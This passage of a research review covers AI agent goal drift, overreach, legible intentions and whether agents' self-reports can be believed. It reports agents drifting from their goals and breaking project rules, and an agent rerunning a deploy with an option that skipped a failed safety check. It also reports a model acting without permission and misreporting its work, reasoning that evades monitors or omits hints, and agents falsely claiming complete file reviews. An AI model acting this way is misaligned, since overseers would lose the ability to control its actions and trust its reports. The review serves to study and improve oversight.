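In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the simulation with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, running the last two with and without extended reasoning. Their score is the share of money in the wrong stocks, with uninvested cash counted at half weight. It describes the portfolio at each step, so an agent can return to zero after a lapse. These scores are therefore not comparable with the earlier ones. Over 30 steps of pressure, with an explicit prompt and the profit goal, every newer model stayed close to zero, while GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

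The newer models did much worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning carried on in the wrong direction and generally made the drift worse. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only the two GPT-5 models recovered consistently. In the hardest variant, the newer models took over after GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and failed to switch back properly over the next ten. Only GPT-5.1 reliably repaired the damage within ten more steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. If a company moves a half-finished job from a cheap model to a better one, the better model may continue the drift.

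How much drift passes from one model to the next depends on the task. Menon and colleagues also had agents order the queue in a simulated emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first. Deaths and messages from the administration pushed the agent to put the sickest first. The study measured drift as the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. Most of the newer models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini, possibly because sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund. Each experiment had only five runs, however. The drift score also doesn't measure whether a change is for the worse, since an agent that drifts here treats the sickest patients first, which most doctors would prefer.

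*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to ordinary work. In each run, a coding agent received 12 feature requests in random order and a rule in the project's instruction file. One rule told the agent to skip a repeated security check because it slowed the software down. Comments in the code argued against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about regulators. A simple program searched each piece of new code to see whether the agent had followed the rule. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each did ten runs per condition.

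When told to skip the security check, GPT-5 mini followed the rule on the first request but broke it every time by the ninth. It showed little drift when the researchers reversed the rule and the comments. When told to export user records without anonymising them, it never broke the rule without the comments but almost always did with them. Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards anonymising the records under that rule. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way, leaving records identifiable when its rule required it to anonymise them.

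Not every violation reflects a preference. When the rule was to write passwords directly into the code, GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly broke it even without hostile comments. But a language model that checked for deliberate violations didn't find the same pattern, so the agents may have lost track of the rule. When there were hostile comments, they gave the agents some reason to think the rule was out of date. A careful new employee who found a notice from the legal department contradicting the instructions would ask someone, but the scoring gave no credit for asking. The codebases were also small and the rules somewhat contrived.

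OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models than any of theirs in the 2026 experiments, so these results don't measure how often the latest agents drift. They are better evidence of how drift happens, because agents copied earlier behaviour in both generations of the stock-trading test.

### Drift and overreach

An agent can also do damage while pursuing exactly the goal it was given. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeagerness. In one case from the company's log, a command to deploy software failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Third, an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file that redirect the agent. Finally, a misaligned model may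 pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice.

Drift doesn't fit neatly under any of these. The agent that skipped the safety check was still pursuing the user's goal of deploying the software, so reminding it of that goal would hardly have helped. The fund manager that drifted had permission to buy every stock it bought. Detecting drift therefore requires comparing the agent's actions with its goal, rather than with its scope as for overreach. The line between drift and planted instructions is less clear, because Saebo and colleagues' comments were also text that someone had placed where the agent would read it. The comments mostly appealed to values that the models already had, whereas a typical planted instruction is just a command.

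OpenAI gave overreach as one of its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, in internal tests the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It also deceived users more than its predecessor, at times misreporting what it had done. OpenAI confirmed the decision. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

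These two changes may be connected. Training a lazy agent not to stop when something gets in its way could also encourage it to overreach by carrying on when it should stop. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain finds it hard to balance laziness against overreach. But OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause, and the press reports give no figures for how often the model overstepped.

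Clearer limits may not stop an agent from overstepping them. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes judged an action to be out of scope and took it anyway.

### When the person's priorities change

The drift experiments mostly treat the original goal as the right one, but in ordinary work the person's goal often changes. The researcher's funder may ask for a different question in the second week, while the agent keeps working from the first week's brief. The resulting mismatch looks the same as one caused by drift, but a remedy for one can make the other worse. In the stock-trading simulation, an agent that ignored every email would get a perfect score, but it would also miss a real change of mind among the fund's investors.

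Menon and colleagues tested whether agents can drop an old goal. Each model pursued profits for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal. After the change, the pressure on the model favoured profits. The researchers counted a model as having switched if its average drift from the old goal was above 0.8 over the next ten steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profits, while Sonnet with reasoning usually switched.

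No message announced the change, so the test resembles someone editing a project's instruction file halfway through the work. How a change arrives seems to matter a lot. In a separate test, the goal was profits in the system prompt and lower emissions in the user message that immediately followed. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run. Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning mostly followed the user, although it had missed the unannounced change in the other test.

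Whether an agent is wrong to follow the user depends on who wrote the two instructions. If the system prompt contains an employer's policy, the GPT-5 models were right to keep to it. But if one person wrote both, the later message is a change of mind, and an agent that always obeys the system prompt will keep working towards a goal that person has dropped.

Corrections can also go out of date, which Lou and colleagues call "corrective obsolescence". Suppose the researcher told the agent in the first week to leave out animal studies. If the review later turns to the drug's safety, those studies matter, but the agent may still have the old correction in its memory.

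The same is true of consent. Anthropic examined the overeager actions its automatic reviewer had failed to block. In most cases, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Sometimes it relied on the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session. In another case, the user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

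### How to keep goals current

Stating the goal more fully has the best direct evidence. In the tests by Arike and colleagues, the more forceful prompt significantly reduced drift under pressure for all four models and both goals. Menon and colleagues explicitly required the models to use the whole budget, including money in stocks the fund already held. With this requirement, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently when it took over from GPT-4o mini, which it had not done before. Most of the other models improved little or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse.

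Both experiments changed the instructions at the start, so they don't show whether repeating the goal midway would help. Repetition may not do much by itself, since distance from the instruction explained little of the drift. GPT-4o mini did drift less when it continued a run that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun, perhaps because Sonnet kept referring to the main goal in its reasoning. But this is weak evidence that repetition helps, because the differences were usually not significant. If the person has changed their mind since the start, repeating the old goal only entrenches it.

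Checkpoints give the person a chance to say so. Lou and colleagues suggest that an agent should need fresh authorisation before it extends a plan beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to outside tools. They don't test this, but the coding experiment suggests that timing matters. A reviewer who looked only at GPT-5 mini's first piece of code would have found nothing wrong, but eight requests later the model was breaking the rule every time.

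A checkpoint should also show the person the work itself, such as the fund's holdings or the list of papers the agent excluded, and not just the agent's summary. Arike and colleagues asked their agents to state their goal at the end of each run, and the models that had drifted more also named the wrong goal more often. Asking those models would have caught much of the drift, but it may work less well with newer models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes an OpenAI report that found two later models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

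Expiring permissions limit what an agent can do with an outdated goal. Anthropic uses a version of this in its coding agent. Switching to the automatic reviewer cancels broad permissions, such as running any command, but keeps narrow ones, such as running a code formatter. Many users had granted the broad permissions for convenience while approving other actions by hand. Anthropic doesn't report how much harm this step prevents on its own.

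A permission could also expire when the reason for it no longer applies. For example, permission to delete branches before Friday's release would end with the release. The user would have to answer more questions, though, and expiry wouldn't prevent drift that needs no special permission, such as buying the wrong stocks. Permissions can also grow when one agent delegates work to another. Anthropic points out that the second agent sees the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so everything it is asked to do looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when it is delegated.

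The case for limiting memory is indirect but fairly strong. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely drifted when they started afresh but did drift when they inherited GPT-4o mini's history. Starting a new session with the current goal would remove that history, along with the user's corrections and everything useful the agent had learned. Some of the problem lies outside the agent's memory, since the wrong stocks would still be in the portfolio and a fresh coding agent would find the same comments in the files.

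A compromise would be to start a new session with a short note instead of the full transcript, giving the current goal, the decisions still in force and the reason for each. None of these experiments tested this. In the literature review, the note would have to include the decision to drop papers from before 2020, but the agent might omit it because it had treated that decision as a detail of the search.

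## How can an agent make its next steps readable to people?

The researcher whose agent drops every paper from before 2020 can object only if she notices in time. Intention communication is any way an agent lets people know what it is trying to do and what it will do next. Some of this is done through messages, but people also infer an agent's intentions by watching it work. The most exact account of how they do this comes from research on robot arms, where the question is often as simple as which cup the robot is reaching for.

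### How an observer infers a goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes mathematically between predictable and legible movement. Predictable movement is what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect, while legible movement lets someone who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. The two can conflict, as when a robot has to pick up the right-hand cup of two that stand close together. Someone who knows the goal would expect a straight reach, but to anyone else that reach could be heading for either cup until quite late.

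The mathematics assumes that people expect a robot to be efficient. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, give the probability that an observer assigns to a goal *G* as

*P*(*G* | path so far) = (1/*Z*) × *P*(*G*) × exp(−*C* − *V*(now, *G*)) / exp(−*V*(start, *G*)).

*P*(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved, and *C* is the cost of the path so far. *V*(now, *G*) is the lowest cost of reaching *G* from the robot's current position, and *V*(start, *G*) is the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. *Z* makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one.

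The formula compares how much effort the robot would have wasted under each possible goal. If the goal is *G*, the whole trip will now take at least *C* + *V*(now, *G*) in effort, when it could have taken *V*(start, *G*). The difference is the effort the robot has already wasted. The observer works this out for each goal and favours the one with the least waste.

Suppose goals A and B are equally likely and each takes 10 units of effort to reach. The robot steps directly towards A, which takes 2 units and leaves 8.0 to A and 8.5 to B. If its goal is A, it has wasted nothing. If its goal is B, it has wasted 2 + 8.5 − 10 = 0.5. The weights are therefore exp(0) = 1 for A and exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 for B, and A's share is 1/1.61, or about 62%. Suppose instead that the robot bends its first step away from B, which also takes 2 units but leaves 8.3 to A and 9.4 to B.

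| First step | Waste if the goal is A | Waste if the goal is B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Bent away from B | 0.3 | 1.4 | 75% |

The bent step makes the trip 3% less efficient and raises the observer's confidence by 13 percentage points. A planner designed for predictability takes the direct step because it is on the most efficient path. One designed for legibility chooses the path along which the observer assigns the true goal the highest average probability, with extra weight on the early part, when the observer knows least.

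The observer's prior beliefs matter as much as the movement. If the observer had initially thought B three times as likely as A, they would give A a 35% chance after the direct step and only 50% after the bent one. An agent therefore has to signal its intention more strongly when it is about to do something its user doesn't expect.

The model also doesn't account for wasted movement. The cost of the path so far is the same whichever goal the robot has, so it cancels out when the observer compares goals. A robot could swing its arm in a loop at a cost of 5, come back to the same place, and leave the probability of A at 62%. A real observer would start to wonder if the robot was going for either cup, or if it had broken down. Exaggeration therefore helps only up to a point, and the formula can't be used to find that point because it covers only a fixed list of goals.

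### Does legible movement help people work with a robot?

Dragan and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups while the participant collected the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins, so anyone who recognised the cup early could start collecting sooner. Each participant worked with three versions of the robot. One moved predictably, one moved legibly, and the third used a standard planner that only has to reach the cup without hitting anything. The main comparison used the third order, in which the robot reached for one of two cups that stood close together.

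Participants recognised the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were quicker. Most of this gain was lost by the end of the order. Fifteen people also finished sooner, but the average difference in total time could have been chance (*p* = 0.27). Video recordings showed that some participants worked out the right cup early but then lost time hesitating and looking back at the robot to make sure. With more practice they might have stopped checking, but the experiment was too short to tell. On the first order, where the cups stood well apart, legible motion had no advantage because the direct reach was already clear enough.

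With the standard planner, people took much longer to recognise the cup and to finish than with either of the other two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard planner, because it produces a different path each time and the researchers deliberately picked the least legible one from a small set.

Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible version. Surprisingly, participants also tended to rate it as more predictable, although it took a less direct path and the robot had moved predictably in the practice round. Some described the efficient motion as inefficient. To check this, Dragan and colleagues asked 16 people online to imagine the movement they expected and then compare videos. These people didn't have to guess the robot's goal, and about 70% of their choices went to the predictable motion. People who have to coordinate with a machine seem to call it predictable when it is easy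 to work with. A survey asking users whether their software agent is predictable may therefore measure how easy it is to work with instead.

Participants also read intentions into the standard planner's erratic path, which came from a partly random search. One said the robot "tricked me", others thought it was searching, and a couple rated this version the most intelligent of the three. People may similarly make up their own explanation for an agent's unexplained behavior and act on it.

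### What should an agent show besides its next action?

Once a participant knows which cup is the robot's target, there is little left to find out. But when an agent proposes a route for a convoy, the operator can see the whole route on a map and still not know why the agent chose it or whether the convoy will arrive with enough fuel.

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide what the operator needs into three levels:

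- Level 1: the agent's current state, its goal and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2: its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3: what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these forecasts are.

The levels correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but an operator can use one without the others, whereas Endsley's build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, it may be enough for the agent to show its proposed action and the expected outcome.

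Level 2 is useful mainly because the operator may have information the agent lacks. Without an explanation, a route that avoids a closed bridge only looks a bit long. If the agent gives the reason, an operator who has just heard that the bridge has reopened can correct the plan.

Making an agent's next steps readable should help people decide when to rely on it. An operator can accept or wrongly override a good plan, and can accept or rightly reject a bad one. Chen and colleagues add a fifth case, in which the operator spots a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. A transparent display should increase both correct acceptance and correct rejection, because an operator who approves everything accepts every good plan but stops none of the bad ones. If only acceptance rises, the display may just be making the agent look competent.

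For the same reason, Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to always increase trust. A display that reveals that an agent is unreliable should make people trust the agent less. Many of the experiments still report higher trust as a benefit, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent was right.

### Experiments that added the levels one at a time

The clearest test of the separate levels used a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, a 2018 review, describes this experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues (2017). Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display. Each participant used four versions of the display, in varying order. The simplest showed the robot's surroundings, resources and current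 goal. The second added the main reason for its current action, such as saving time. The third added predictions, including when the robot would arrive and what resources it would use. The fullest also showed how uncertain the displayed information was.

The predictions made the most difference. Participants forecast the robot's actions better with them than with either simpler display. They also understood its reasoning better than when they saw the reason without the predictions. They trusted the robot more, and their workload didn't change. These effects were modest, since the choice of display accounted for about 6% of the variation in understanding and 10% of the variation in trust.

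The review reports no gain from adding the reason alone. This is weak evidence against explaining an agent's reasoning, because the explanation was a single icon. Marking the uncertainty brought no further benefit, perhaps because the participants didn't have to decide whether to rely on the robot. Uncertainty should matter more to someone who has to approve or reject a plan.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, gave participants such a decision. Playing the operator of several kinds of unmanned vehicle, they received an agent's top recommendation and its second choice of plan for every mission. Each participant worked with three levels of transparency. According to the 2018 review, performance and trust both rose with transparency, without the extra workload or slower decisions one would expect from a fuller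 screen. *Human/AI collaborations improve via Army Research Laboratory program* (Iriarte, 2018), a trade magazine's account of the army programme behind this work, reports that people became better both at accepting correct plans and at rejecting wrong ones. If so, greater transparency did more than make people likelier to agree with the agent.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. According to the review, Helldin and colleagues (2014) showed operators how accurate the sensors were and how uncertain an automatic classifier was about its targets. The operators classified more targets correctly, but they took longer to decide and had a higher workload. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, found no significant differences in situation awareness or workload in tests of the squad robot. Chen, Barnes and colleagues nevertheless conclude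 that task performance "consistently" improved across their studies as agents became more transparent.

Their conclusion is probably right for the kind of task they studied, in which an operator compares a few plans on a carefully designed screen, but it is less clear how far it applies beyond that. The people who developed the model also ran most of these experiments, and they had refined the displays' icons through user testing. The extra time and workload seem to depend on how much the operator has to read, and a software agent can produce far more text than any of these displays contained.

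### What a software agent has to make clear

A software agent can say in a sentence what it will do next, while a robot arm has to bend its path to show where it is going. Writing that sentence takes almost no work, but the user has to read it, so the designer has to choose what the agent should say and when.

Bansal and colleagues organise this choice around five questions that a user may have before, during and after a task. The table applies them to the agent that deleted old branches, using invented details.

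| When | What the user needs to know | What the agent could have reported |
|---|---|---|
| Before | What can the agent do? | It can delete branches on the shared server as well as on the developer's machine. |
| Before | What is it about to do? | It will delete 14 remote branches, three of which contain unfinished work. |
| During | What is it doing now? | It has deleted nine and stopped at one that a colleague changed this morning. |
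| After | Were there side effects? | A colleague's tests now fail because they relied on a deleted branch. |
| After | Did it achieve the goal? | Six branches remain, including two whose age it couldn't determine. |

Telling users what an agent can do is harder than it seems. Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart a public dataset about leaves. It could browse the web at the time, but it drew the chart from simulated data because the tool it used to run code had no internet access. A "can browse the web" label would have been accurate but still misleading. More documentation doesn't solve this for ordinary users, who are unlikely to read the 60-odd pages OpenAI published about GPT-4.

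Reports during the task matter because a good plan can run into unexpected problems. A user may approve a plan to compare office supplies across several shops, and then the cheapest shop turns out not to ship until next month. The agent needs to tell the user this before it pays. Afterwards, it needs to report anything it did beyond the request. In another of the paper's examples, an agent books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to lower the price, which the user wouldn't learn from the booking confirmation.

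Whether the agent achieved its goal may be the hardest thing to show. For example, the text of a literature review doesn't reveal how thoroughly the agent searched. Bansal and colleagues suggest linking claims to their sources and giving an overview that users can expand for detail. Links help a reader check the review's claims but do little to help them notice what it left out.

Software agents can also be hard to predict. An agent asked twice for the same chart may fetch the data the first time and generate it from memory the second. A user who has watched it do the job properly once will expect it to do so again. Designers could reduce this problem by having the agent always follow the steps that users rely on, such as fetching the data, and letting it vary the rest.

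An agent can look inconsistent when it is behaving sensibly. Bansal and colleagues describe a shopping agent that buys an apparently overpriced part because it knows the cheaper one won't fit. In terms of the legibility formula, the user and the agent disagree about *V*, the cost of the cheapest way to the goal. The user thinks the cheaper part would have worked, sees the extra spending as waste, and starts to suspect that the agent is pursuing a different goal. The agent has to tell the user that the cheaper part won't fit, which is level 2 information, because a more revealing sequence of purchases wouldn't help.

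### Why a full log is not a readable intention

Showing everything an agent does is the simplest way to make it transparent, but many of the logged steps reveal little about its intention. For example, the branch agent's first listing is an efficient step whether the agent wants to print a list or delete the branches. By the legibility formula, it therefore leaves the observer's probabilities unchanged, no matter how many times the agent repeats it.

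A log also mostly shows what has already happened. Software agents work so fast that the user may see a deletion in the log only after the branches are gone. And a list of commands covers only part of level 1, since it includes the actions but not the goal, the reasons or the expected result. The user has to work these out, which intention communication is supposed to make unnecessary.

People may miss an important line even when it is in the log. Suppose an agent writes 300 lines and three of them change something on a shared server. A user who reads a random tenth of the log has a 73% chance (0.9³) of missing all three. If the agent lists those three separately, the user can read them all in a few seconds. Bansal and colleagues make the same point with a social media agent whose one important notice got lost among dozens of routine ones.

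The full log is still worth keeping, because people can use it to find out exactly what happened after something goes wrong and to check the agent's own account of its work. But neither use is a reason to show it to a user who is deciding whether to let the agent continue.

### Plan previews, progress displays and summaries

Software agents mainly communicate their intentions through a plan shown before the work, a progress display during it and a summary at the end. None of the experiments above tested these methods with agents built on language models, and Bansal and colleagues offer design ideas without measuring their effects. Any conclusions about such agents are therefore extrapolated from robot arms and simulated vehicles, although some seem fairly safe to draw.

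A plan preview usually lists steps, as in Microsoft's prototype, where users edit the plan before work starts. The squad robot experiment suggests that a preview should also state the expected result. If a coding agent plans to "delete branches untouched for 90 days", adding "this will leave six branches and remove three with unfinished work" gives the developer a specific result to object to. Mercado and colleagues' agent also showed a second choice next to its recommendation. A coding agent could list archiving the branches as its second choice, which would show the developer that it had considered deletion and preferred it to archiving.

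The preview can cover some steps in less detail than others. Bansal and colleagues advise concentrating on surprising steps, and the legibility formula supports this, since a user who strongly expects something else needs more evidence to change their mind. But the agent can misjudge what will surprise the user in just the cases that matter. An agent that assumed "old branches" included the remote ones would have had no reason to think that deleting them was surprising. It seems safer to describe irreversible steps in full, whether or not the agent expects them to surprise the user.

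A progress display can borrow more directly from legible motion. The agent can often choose the order of its steps, so it can do the revealing ones early. Before deleting branches, for example, it could do a trial run that prints exactly which ones the command would remove. This takes one extra command, like the robot's detour of 0.3. Anyone watching would learn a lot from the trial run, because it would be wasted effort if the agent only wanted to print a list. It only helps if the agent then leaves enough time for someone to react, and the tea experiment suggests people will use some of that time to double-check.

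After that, the display should mostly report departures from the plan. A developer who approved the deletion of 14 branches doesn't need a notice for each one, but does need to know if the agent finds that a colleague changed one of them this morning. A progress bar wouldn't show this, because it looks the same whether or not the agent is still following the plan.

A summary comes too late to prevent mistakes in the work it covers, but in a long job it also describes the starting point for the next stage. The most useful summary probably begins with permanent changes and side effects, followed by anything the agent left out or couldn't verify. In the literature review, "I excluded papers from before 2020" belongs near the top. No display format can prevent an agent from omitting such a line or misreporting what it did, and a clear preview doesn't ensure that the user will reject a bad plan.

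Designers could test their own displays using the method from the experiments with operators: mix some bad plans in with the good ones, then measure how many of each kind users accept and how long they take to decide. Asking users whether they like the display is much easier, but their answers may be unreliable. The people who made tea with the robot rated its less direct motion as the more predictable.

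## Can people believe what an agent says it intends?

A plan preview that lists 14 branches to delete is useful only if the agent then deletes those 14 and no others. An agent might say it will delete only branches with finished work, to tidy the server, and then delete three with unfinished work.

The agent may not have known what it would do. If it wrote the sentence before listing the branches, it hadn't yet had to decide what counts as finished. Or its stated reason may not have been its actual reason. Perhaps it followed an instruction to developers, in a file comment, to remove anything older than 90 days, and didn't mention it. It may also have already found the three unfinished branches and deliberately left them out so that the user would approve.

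To tell these apart, researchers need testable definitions of "knowing" and "on purpose". An agent knows what it will do if it predicts its own behaviour better than someone who knows only how such agents generally behave. To test a stated reason, a researcher can delete the comment and run the task again. If the agent now spares the three branches, the comment mattered, and an accurate account would have mentioned it. A false statement looks deliberate if the truth was already in the agent's record and the agent changes the statement depending on what it would achieve. Ignorance should produce both flattering and unflattering errors, whatever the stakes. But a flattering error doesn't prove intent, since a model could have picked it up from training text that describes AI assistants favourably.

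### Do models know how they will behave?

Some earlier experiments suggested that models can predict their own behaviour, up to a point. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Laine and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4, were fairly good at predicting their own answers to hypothetical prompts. But when two decision rules fitted a situation equally well, the models could barely predict which one they would use. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour.

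If most models behave alike, a model's prediction about itself may be correct only because it is true of models in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, therefore compared each model's predictions about itself with its predictions about "capable AI agents in general". Their nine evaluations covered behaviours such as cheating on tasks and breaking a company's policies. In one, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushed back, then asked the model to predict those rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions carried no information.

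| What the predictor saw | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 (a different model reading the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |

More information helped predict a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. The average of other models' self-descriptions was a better predictor (0.35) than the model's own. The larger models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, though the results were too uncertain to rule out a small advantage.

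Models did give more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. Where a high rate would be harmful, they put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower. The gap could reflect concealment as well as ignorance. On one benchmark of harmful behaviour, models almost always denied any when asked about themselves, but gave varied and more informative answers about agents in general. However, a survey technique that lets respondents admit something indirectly didn't draw out anything more. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that they can't fully separate the two explanations.

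These results apply most directly to a promise like "I would never delete a colleague's work". An agent that has just written a plan can read it back, so its statement about the next command is probably more reliable than one about what it will do when something goes wrong. On the agent tasks, the models saw only the opening situation, which would make a long task hard for anyone to forecast. Still, a user who wants to know how an agent handles a refused login would learn more from a record of similar agents in that position than from asking it. Training a model on its own record is a less promising fix. When Blandfort and Pawar tried it, the model got better at predicting the behaviour it had been trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour.

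### Does written reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

Most recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. They usually test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a suggested answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

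In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025, not the group that studied operators' displays) tested whether models acknowledged using six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was usually longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not a sign of honesty. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

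Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Such percentages are rough. When Young used three methods to classify the reasoning in the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A simpler keyword count in the same study may matter more to users, who often see only the final answer. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. Young interprets this as the models suppressing their recognition of the hint. But the answers may omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a person who reads only the answer usually doesn't learn that the hint influenced it.

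The hints planted in these experiments may make the problem look worse than it is in normal use, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmark questions too. One sign is that a model switches its line of argument to reach the same answer to two contradictory questions. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

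The newest results are worse for agents, which get much of their information from files and web pages. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board was voting on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue suggested the user's politics. The cue appeared with the same wording in either the user's message or a tool result. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as browser history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

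In all 15 models, the reasoning was less likely to record a decision to suit the user when the cue came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Raw material also lowered the rate in every model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap between the two channels. The measure is strict, because it counts reasoning as silent if it mentions the preference but never states a decision to follow it. The models were also writing opinions rather than carrying out tasks. Still, the situation is similar to one where an agent finds a persuasive comment in a file, and Gema and colleagues' results suggest that the agent's reasoning might not record that the comment had changed its plan.

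None of these tests shows that models lie about their reasons. A hint may change an answer through a process that never appears in the text, in which case the model isn't hiding anything.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

An agent's reasoning doesn't have to be complete to help a supervisor, but it must reveal misbehaviour often enough. OpenAI calls this monitorability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), monitorability was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

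OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this in ordinary conditions, when nobody had told the model to hide anything. A second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, seeing only its reasoning, only its actions, or both. The monitor generally did worse on Astra than on Sol when it saw only the reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was longer. The monitor also did worse on Astra overall when it saw both reasoning and actions. It did better when it saw only the actions, though OpenAI attributes some of that gain to quirks of the tests.

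OpenAI doesn't know why Astra can control its reasoning better. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning in training, and that changes to the model's architecture didn't cause this. Astra can also do more without any written reasoning, which leaves less to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can do more computation without putting it into words. Several outside safety experts feared that other companies would take this further in later models, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

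OpenAI stresses that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that told the model to evade, and that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol. It replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with both models and flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, and a model that writes down less of its reasoning would get fewer flags even if it behaved the same. But Astra also did better in tests that counted outcomes, such as unauthorised payments. In simulated workplaces with default safeguards, 3.0% of Astra's runs ended badly, compared with 8.0% of Sol's. Astra therefore probably does behave better than Sol, though how much better is less certain.

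OpenAI warns that if later models decline in the same way, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

### Do agents report accurately what they have done?

A report on past work should be easier to get right than a prediction, because the agent has a record to consult. Such reports are also what most supervisors read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* by asking agents to review a set of files and say how they had scoped the review. The tasks included checking mathematical proofs and auditing the security of a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so every review was feasible.

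The researchers then checked the log of each agent's actions. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the results of the agent's commands. By this lenient standard, 12 models left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in only about one in five.

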